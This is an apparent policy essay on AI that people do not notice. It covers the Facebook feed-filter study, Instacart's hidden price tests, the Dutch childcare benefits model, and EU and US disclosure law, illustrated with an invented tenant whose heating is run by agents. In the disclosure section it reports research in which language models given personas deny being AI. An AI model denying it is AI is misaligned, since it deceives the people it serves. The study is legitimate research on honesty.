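Chatbots seem to have done little to change how often people think they interact with AI. In the 2022 survey, 55% thought they did so at least several times a week. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a later Pew figure of 57%. All these surveys covered Americans, and Gallup's came before Amazon and Google put language models into their home assistants in 2025. They are a poor guide to what people in other countries know, or to what Americans know in late 2026.

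Pollsters can also ask only about uses of AI that they know about. In 2015, a Dutch pollster couldn't have asked parents about the model that scored their applications for childcare benefits, because the tax authorities had kept it secret. Someone who answered all of Pew's questions correctly might still know nothing about the controller in her own building. Recognising that a product contains AI is also much easier than recognising what the AI has decided, and of the three ways AI can go unseen, an unseen decision is the hardest to detect.

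### What Facebook users thought had happened

To find out what people wrongly believe about a system, researchers need a record of what it did. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) obtained one for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, a study of 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Facebook's software includes only some of the posts by a user's friends in the news feed. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something publicly, then asked whether the post would appear in their feed.

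Of the 40 participants, 25 didn't know that Facebook hid anything. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with what Facebook had put in their feed. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed those friends never posted. One participant thought a friend had closed her account because of family trouble. Another, whose remark gives the paper its title, had never seen a certain friend's posts and had concluded that the two weren't close.

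People who don't know about a system still look for explanations of its effects, and they tend to blame the people they can see, including themselves. The tenant, for example, might blame her landlord for a cold bedroom. Finding out later doesn't always undo the harm. One participant came across a post from a friend who had needed support and said they would have replied if they had seen it earlier.

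Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, including some who had known about the filter. But by the end, 21 had come to appreciate the filter, because many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between their friends that didn't involve them. When the researchers let participants rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". They disagreed more with how the filter had sorted their friends, and moved 43% of them to a different category.

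Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and 21 had started trying to influence what appeared in it. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

The participants who had worked out for themselves that the filter existed were the more active users. All seven who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, since Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed knew. Neither years of membership nor number of friends made a noticeable difference. The causation could run the other way, because people who know about a filter have more reason to adjust it. But if people mostly learn about a system by changing its settings and watching the results, affected people will learn little about background AI. The tenant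 could live with the heating agent for ten years and learn nothing about it, because she has no settings to change.

The study of 40 people is still good evidence of the kind of mistake people make, but it is too small to show how common such mistakes are. More users presumably know by now that Facebook filters its feed.

### Instacart's price tests

A suspicious Facebook user could compare a friend's page with the feed, but a shopper looking at the price of eggs has nothing to compare it with. In 2022 Instacart, an American company that sells supermarkets' groceries online, bought Eversight, whose AI software runs experiments on prices. On a web page for retailers, Instacart wrote that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible.

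Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) explains how outsiders exposed the experiments. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. In September 2025 they ran five tests, four by video call and one in a conference room in Washington. In each test, volunteers opened the same shop on Instacart at the same time, put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets and took screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable screenshots.

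Seventy-four percent of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. At one Safeway supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw a total of $114.34 for a basket that cost others up to $123.93.

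The total for a basket varied by about 7% on average. Groundwork applied this to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates a household of four spends on groceries in a year, and got about $1,200. That is the gap between a household that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. If the software assigns people at random for each test, as Instacart says, most households would get some high prices and some low ones, and the yearly gap would be much smaller.

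Instacart also said that its tests used no personal or demographic data. The researchers found that age, race, gender and income didn't explain who paid more, which is consistent with Instacart's statement. But their sample was 193 people and wasn't representative, so they could have missed a small effect.

According to Instacart, most customers see the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8% saw it at $3.99. Nobody could tell from the screen whether $4.89 was the standard price. If it was, the experiment gave the other shoppers a discount. The crossed-out "original" price didn't help, because it also varied, from $5.29 to $5.59 for a bottle of ketchup that cost everyone $4.99.

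Shoppers who suspected something would also have struggled to know which company to complain to. Two of the five shops were branches of Target, which told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large to make it.

Groundwork Collaborative published the findings on 9 December 2025 in *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (2025). Instacart ended the programme thirteen days later, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). By then the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was also investigating the company, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing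 Experiments* (2025). The pressure worked quickly, but creating it required hundreds of people to coordinate their shopping.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Losing a few dollars on groceries is minor compared with what happened in the Netherlands, where families lost their homes after a hidden model marked them as risky.

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those on low incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a model in 2013 to score applications for the risk of inaccuracy. The model could change how it worked as it processed cases, without anyone programming the change. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores.

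When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended its payments and the file went to a civil servant who couldn't see what had produced the score. Parents had to send more evidence that they were entitled to the money, but when they asked what was missing or wrong, they often got no answer. A missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If the authorities labelled parents as fraudsters and wanted more than €3,000 back, they presumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parents repay it in instalments.

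One mother, a student with three children under six, got a bill for more than €100,000. She told herself that it was a big mistake and not to worry, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm involving AI. The ordeal lasted nine years. She had no way of knowing that a model might have flagged her, so it was sensible to treat the bill as a clerical error.

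The public learned of the harm before it learned that a model was involved. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families, and in 2018 the affair became a national scandal. The use of a self-learning model became known in 2019. The Dutch Data Protection Authority did not officially establish that nationality had played a part in the scores until July 2020, seven years after the model came into use. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet fell in January 2021. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

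Amnesty blames the model for only part of this. Politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, officials applied the rules rigidly, and the authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. A family with a missing signature could have been ruined even if a civil servant had selected its file without the model. Parents who knew about the model could have challenged how the authorities had chosen them, although knowing wouldn't have cancelled the bill.

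No family could have found the discrimination in its own letters, because it showed only when many applicants were compared. The same was true of Instacart's prices, but 193 screenshots were enough to expose those. Outsiders couldn't run the tax authorities' model, however, and it took an official with legal powers to find out what was in it.

Such systems remained in use after the scandal. In July 2024, DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the data protection authority believed very little had changed. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

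Neither case required a supervisor agent. Instacart used software for pricing experiments, and the tax authorities used a scoring model and civil servants. A supervisor that recorded its reasons in plain words, as HearthNet's does, might have given the civil servants an explanation to pass on to parents, if they were willing to do so.

### Control and consent

Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, argues that a hidden system may reduce people's freedom even if it makes no mistakes and costs nobody any money. He starts with the paradox that ambient intelligence is supposed to give people more control over their surroundings by having them hand control to machines.

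David Tennenhouse, then at Intel, saw no problem in that. If hundreds of devices surround a person and each waits for her instructions, she becomes little more than a part that passes signals between them. By letting the devices handle trivial decisions, she gains time for the important ones. Brey accepts that people can gain control this way, but he lists four ways in which they can lose it:

- the system misjudges what the person wants
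- the system judges correctly, but she has to negotiate with it or feels pressure to accept its choice
- the system also serves somebody else, such as a company with something to sell
- somebody else uses the system to watch her.

Someone who doesn't know about the system won't feel pressured by it, but not knowing makes the other three losses worse. Brey mentions a proposal for manual overrides, but people can use them only if they know that a system has made a decision.

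He doubts that better technology would solve this. A system that guesses people's wishes badly will often act against them, while a better one may reach its conclusions in such a complicated way that it can't explain them, leaving people to distrust either the machine or themselves. He wrote this long before language models could produce a readable reason for each decision. Those reasons address part of his worry if they are accurate and somebody shows them to the person concerned.

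Brey suggests that people may lose freedom even when the system guesses correctly, because they are letting another agent judge what they want. On its own, this seems too strong, since a woman who asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant hasn't lost any freedom worth worrying about. But she chose to let the friend decide, and she can order for herself at the next meal. The tenant never agreed to let a system choose the temperature, and she can't take back that choice because she doesn't know the system exists.

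Consent is a similar problem because, as Brey points out, computers meant to be everywhere, out of sight and acting on their own initiative can't keep stopping to ask for permission. Designers therefore have to build the permissions in. Most people end up trusting settings that someone else chose, because a home with 30,000 decisions a day leaves them little alternative.

Even when people are asked for consent, they may have too much to lose by refusing. Brey quotes the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who imagines a public building that people may enter only if they accept unacceptable data collection. People who need what is inside can't simply walk away. The tenant could similarly refuse the heating agent by moving out. Brey also questions how much an agreement is worth when people barely understand what data a system collects or how a company might use it. Instacart's shoppers couldn't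 give informed consent at all, because they didn't know about the experiment.

### Which systems people can safely ignore

Nobody has time to learn about every mechanism that affects them, and most people would gain nothing from trying. Nearly half of Pew's respondents failed to identify the AI in a spam filter, and there is no sign that this harmed them. If every filter, lamp and lift carried a notice about its AI, people would stop reading the notices, including the few that mattered. In the Facebook study, half the participants ended up grateful for a filter that many of them hadn't known about, which gives this view some support.

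An email user and her email company both want spam gone. She can usually check the junk folder and recover a message, and she can judge the filter's results without knowing what happens in other people's inboxes. If the filter deleted messages outright, including a job offer, she would have good reason to want to know.

When a shopper pays a higher price, the seller gains exactly what she loses. She also can't judge the price on its own, because $4.79 for eggs seems ordinary until she learns that someone else paid $3.99. Shops have always tested prices, as Instacart replied, but customers in a physical shop normally see the same price tag and can check the tag in the shop across the road. Instacart's price differences were small and apparently random, so the case for telling shoppers about them rests more on shoppers' ability to compare prices than on the harm to any one shopper.

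A benefits check differs from both because the state can stop a family's income while it investigates. The family can't defend itself without knowing the reason. The tax authorities also weren't neutral, since the money they seized had to pay for the system.

It helps to ask whether people would act differently if they knew about the AI. Most would do nothing about a hallway light. Shoppers might buy their eggs elsewhere, and the Dutch parents could have challenged their selection years earlier. How to inform people, such as through a notice or a public register, is a separate question.

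The tenant would act differently if she knew. She could ring her daughter, complain to the operator or plug in a heater. If the operator earns money when she uses less power, her heating is also more like a price than a spam filter. She can feel that her bedroom is cold, but not that the flat upstairs is at 21°C while hers is at 18°C. To find that out, the tenants would have to compare thermometer readings taken at the same time, as the Instacart volunteers did with prices.

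## Does telling people help, and what does the law require?

The simplest way to help the tenant is to tell her that software sets her heating. Since August 2026, European law has required some AI systems to be identified as AI, but this rule was written mainly for AI that talks to people, which most of the AI in her flat never does.

### Asking a machine whether it is one

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models admit to being AI when asked. They wanted a form of disclosure that would still work if a company left the label off its app. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model. They counted evasive answers as failures.

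When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most models said they were AI almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the instructions also told the model never to say it was AI, every model said so less than 1.5% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to always disclose when asked, but the rate stayed below 25%.

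The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer ones have long since replaced, and each test was a single question in English. Current models may well do better. The more lasting finding is that whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence over whether people get an honest answer. A care agency might give its telephone agent a name and personality to make it friendlier, and unintentionally make it more likely to deny being AI.

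Gausen and colleagues accept that disclosure on request can't help people who never think to ask. Almost no one thinks to ask about background AI. The tenant, for example, has no reason to ask a radiator whether it uses AI, and the radiator has no way to reply.

### Notices without a screen

The operator could send notices before anyone asks, but a radiator has nowhere to show them. Gausen and colleagues also point out that labels lose their effect as people get used to them. A tenant who got a notice for every decision would soon ignore the one about her bedroom.

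Deciding what a notice should contain is also hard when several agents contribute to one outcome. Suppose the tenant asks why her bedroom is at 18°C. A rule her daughter wrote in March prompted the energy agent to propose that temperature, and the supervisor approved it. A notice could explain all of this without telling her who can turn the heating up.

People who build multi-agent systems also disagree about what to tell users. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems and used them at work. One said that companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it can't. Another thought it was too early to show ordinary users the inner workings, which developers need to see to find faults. A third wanted logs that would let developers and users follow the agents' messages step by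 step.

The interviewees all knew their systems existed and had chosen to use them. The framework that Naik and colleagues drew from the interviews covers developers, users and governance, and the tenant doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The suggestion about limits would still help her. A notice such as "This system does not detect illness" would fit on a thermostat, and she would know from it that she needs to speak up when she is ill.

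Publishing more information doesn't necessarily make a system more transparent. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) distinguishes nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, from effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. An organisation can even hide something by releasing so much other information that nobody finds it. For public services, the paper proposes that information should be technically possible to produce, relate to people's lives and give them some way to act.

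A full log of the supervisor's messages would probably pass only the first of these tests, while the small thermostat display suggested earlier would pass all three. Murray-Rust and colleagues also prefer real-time information, because a late explanation leaves more time for harm and makes it harder for people to respond.

This suggests notifying people when the agents change something. The display could stay blank while the flat is at its usual temperature and light up when the agents lower it, perhaps a few evenings a week, so the tenant would have a reason to look. A weekly summary could instead report decisions that leave the temperature unchanged, such as a refusal of extra heating during her chest infection, though she would have to read it.

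### Signs and registers

In a street or a station, the usual form of notice is a sign. Signs reach people who have no account or app, but those people can often do little with the information. A passer-by who objects to a camera can cross the road, but someone who lives behind it has to walk past it every day. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's remark that "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil."

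A public algorithm register lists the systems that a city or government uses. Few people who receive a parking fine are likely to consult it. Murray-Rust and colleagues make a similar point about freedom of information requests, which are obscure to many individuals but useful to committed groups. Registers probably work similarly, with journalists and campaigners as their most important readers.

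A detailed public register could protect even people who never open it. If the Dutch tax authorities had been required in 2013 to list their childcare benefits model and its inputs, a reporter could have asked about nationality years before the data protection authority confirmed that nationality played a role. An entry with only the words "risk model, childcare benefits" would have been much less useful.

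The EU's AI Act provides for a database of this kind. It includes systems in a high-risk area that their makers consider harmless. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, shortened those entries to reduce paperwork. Makers must still document why they consider a system harmless, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Neither this database nor a city's register would normally list the heating agent in a private flat.

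### Challenging a decision without understanding it

Contestability is people's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on Walmsley's argument that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how a system reached it. The tenant can object that she is cold without knowing how the supervisor weighed the price of power against her health, but she needs to reach someone who will listen and who can change the setting.

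Others think explanations make it possible to challenge a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) calls this the usual view in design and policy, and adds that laws and policies that call for explanations often don't specify whether people should get them before or after the decision. The two views are partly compatible, because an operator that has to answer challenges will also have to give reasons. Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore treat contestability as both an alternative to transparency and a route to it.

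Whether an explanation helps depends on what it explains. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have led to a different result, such as that a bank would have approved her loan if she had earned €3,000 more. This is useful if she accepts the refusal and wants to succeed next time, but much less so if the bank has confused her with someone else. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that people need other kinds of evidence, which should convince decision makers that their own ethical standards require them to change a decision. It also points out that decision makers often have little incentive to provide evidence that people could use against them.

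*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the mistake sometimes lies outside the model. An explanation such as "Your flat would have stayed at 21°C if power had been cheaper" may be accurate and still direct a tenant's attention to the wrong thing, if the real fault is that nobody recorded her chest infection. For a challenge to trigger a review, the paper requires only evidence of a serious possibility of error. A thermometer reading and a note from her doctor should be enough.

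Having a person review only contested decisions is more practical than having them review every decision, and it needn't be expensive. As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator serves 10,000 flats, one household in twenty asks for a review each month, and each review takes 20 minutes. The operator would have 500 reviews a month, which would take about 167 hours, or roughly the work of one full-time employee.

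The household also needs a single contact for help, even if different firms supplied the heating, door and medication agents. A telephone number on the thermostat would be enough, as long as the person who answers can change the heating immediately and work out later which supplier was at fault. Someone who could only read out the system's reasons would be of little use.

Complaints are unlikely to reveal a pattern across households, such as a system that keeps older tenants' homes colder than younger tenants'. Someone with access to many households' records has to look for it.

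### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and on deployers, which use one under their own authority. An operator can be both. Someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer under the Act.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or education. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of those products. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules before they took effect. The table shows the four articles that matter most for notice, oversight and review.

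| Article | Main duty | Who owes it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| 26 | Assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and inform workers and others subject to certain decisions | Deployer | The same dates |
| 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by bodily traits; mark and label artificial content | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for marking by older generative systems |
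| 86 | Explain the AI's role in certain significant decisions, on request | Deployer | Formally 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed high-risk rules |

The European Parliament and Council left Article 86 unamended, so it formally applies already. But it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Anyone who asks for an explanation under Article 86 before then will probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

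The postponed rules will also exempt many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same design without complying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator can replace an agent's AI model overnight, so whether the agent has to comply will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

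Breaches of Article 50 can already lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

### The tenant

Suppose the invented flat is in Dublin. Home heating isn't one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The Omnibus also makes it harder to argue that the heating agent is a safety component. It limits the term to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency. A company that sells the agent only as a way to save money therefore has a good case that the agent falls outside that definition, even though a cold flat can make an 81-year-old ill.

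The remaining provision, Article 50, requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, interpret direct interaction as an exchange in both directions. They exclude spam filters, recommendation systems and messages between AI systems that aren't meant to reach a person. This duty therefore doesn't require anyone to tell the tenant about messages between the energy agent and the supervisor.

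The duty does cover the agents when they talk to people:

- If the medication agent speaks to the tenant and she can answer, it must tell her that it is AI, in a way that takes account of her age.
- If an agent rings the care agency about the rota, it should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is calling.
- When an agent asks the daughter to approve something, it should identify itself again, including when it relies on another AI system's output.

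The tenant could argue that the heating agent interacts with her too, since the guidelines accept physical actions as a form of exchange. That argument might hold if she turned the dial and the agent responded, but it is hard to call it an exchange when the agent lowers the temperature by itself.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, probably gives her her strongest right to learn that the system exists. Because the company holds information about her medication and her home, it generally has to tell her what it collects and why, even if the information came from her daughter.

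Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

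One evening at 18°C is probably not significant enough, although a whole winter might be. The company could also argue that the decision wasn't solely automated if the daughter had approved it. She may have tapped "yes" without reading the request. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement doesn't count, but the tenant would have to show that her approval was token.

*EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for companies from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, explains that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part, so the article would avoid that dispute. But it doesn't help the tenant, because her heating isn't a high-risk use.

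New York has a narrower rule about prices. Since November 2025, state law has required many sellers that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." If the flat were in New York and the operator charged the daughter a personalised subscription fee, the operator would normally have to show her that label. The label wouldn't tell her what other customers paid. The law doesn't apply to the tenant's temperature, and it wouldn't cover Instacart's price tests if, as the company said, they used no personal data.

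### The care worker

The care worker's rights depend largely on who uses the record of her visits. Suppose her agency has an AI system that reads the door log, rates her punctuality and assigns her shifts. Employment is one of the listed high-risk areas, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the Omnibus did not change the substance of that list. From December 2027, the agency would therefore have to tell her about the system before using it and assign a competent person to oversee it. If a decision seriously affected her, she could ask for an explanation.

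Until then, she has to rely mainly on data protection and employment law. The GDPR already requires the agency to tell her what data it collects about her, and Article 22 may apply if software alone cuts her hours. The AI Act's ban on most systems that infer people's emotions at work is already in force, so the agency can't use an AI camera in the flat to judge whether she seems cheerful.

But if only the daughter reads the log, the AI Act places no deployer duties on her, because she is a private individual. Domestic workers such as the nannies described earlier may lack the protection of those duties for the same reason. A family that watches its nanny with an AI camera could claim that this use is purely personal, though the nanny could reply that employing someone isn't. The European Commission's examples of private use, such as homework and a family Christmas card, are very different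 from monitoring a nanny.

California's rules would also cover the agency, if it were large enough for the state's privacy law to apply. From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated technology for significant decisions about people must tell them beforehand, explain a decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Significant decisions include assigning work and setting pay. Companies can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

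These rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making, or comes close to it. They don't apply if a manager reads the care worker's score, considers other information and makes the decision herself. The list of significant decisions also includes housing, but only providing or refusing a home, so it wouldn't cover how warm a tenant's home is kept.

### The passer-by

Suppose the door agent has a camera that recognises faces and also films people walking past. The Commission's guidelines give automated face-recognition entry as an example of a system that only collects data passively, so the rule on interaction does not require notice to passers-by.

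If the system also guessed people's moods or sorted them by age, another part of Article 50 would require the deployer to inform everyone exposed to it. That duty would apply to a landlord or a company, but not to the daughter if she ran the camera for her own purposes. The company that sold the camera would still have its duties as a provider.

The GDPR covers more here. It exempts purely household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* (2014) that a home camera that also films a public street doesn't qualify for this exemption. The daughter would then have to inform passers-by, which in practice means putting up a sign. People could easily read a sign about the camera without realising that software was comparing their faces with a list.

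The California rules and the New York law are unlikely to help the passer-by, because the camera does not set a price or make any of the listed decisions about her. If she stopped and the door agent spoke to her through an intercom, it would have to say that it was AI. Her right to be told is less clear when the system silently compares her face with a list.

### Human oversight of fast agents

Even where the high-risk rules apply, they will be hard to fit to systems of agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. They argue that these assumptions suited older kinds of AI. They conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

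They illustrate the problem with an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run. The first attempt lost money. A second attempt used better models, better tools and another agent as "CEO", a supervisor of sorts, and results in Anthropic's own offices improved considerably. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have misled a regulator about the risk at the *Journal*.

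Speed makes Article 14's requirement of effective human oversight hard to meet. People must be able to understand the system well enough to monitor, override and stop it, in proportion to the risk. The article doesn't require them to review every decision, which would take 84 hours for the 30,240 decisions that the seven-agent home makes in a day, at ten seconds each. Limits set in advance, together with a working off switch and regular inspection, might satisfy the article if they aren't just for show.

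Gardhouse and colleagues think the oversight duties are a poor fit for systems meant to run largely without people. Their objection is strongest where harm builds up over many small actions. It is weaker for a single serious act, such as opening the front door to a stranger, because the system can wait for a person to decide.

Responsibility is also spread across "many hands". One company may train the model, another build the agents, a third run the service and a fourth use it. Each depends on the others for information, and agents make the gaps in each company's knowledge more serious. The company that uses the system may have to appoint an overseer without knowing why the supervisor agent ranks one agent's proposal above another's.

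Public authorities could look for patterns that no single household can see. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus that bodies protecting fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. These bodies now make their requests through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Such documents should exist for a shift-planning system used by care agencies once the high-risk rules apply. There may be very few for the tenant's heating agent, because the Act's main record-keeping duties don't cover it.
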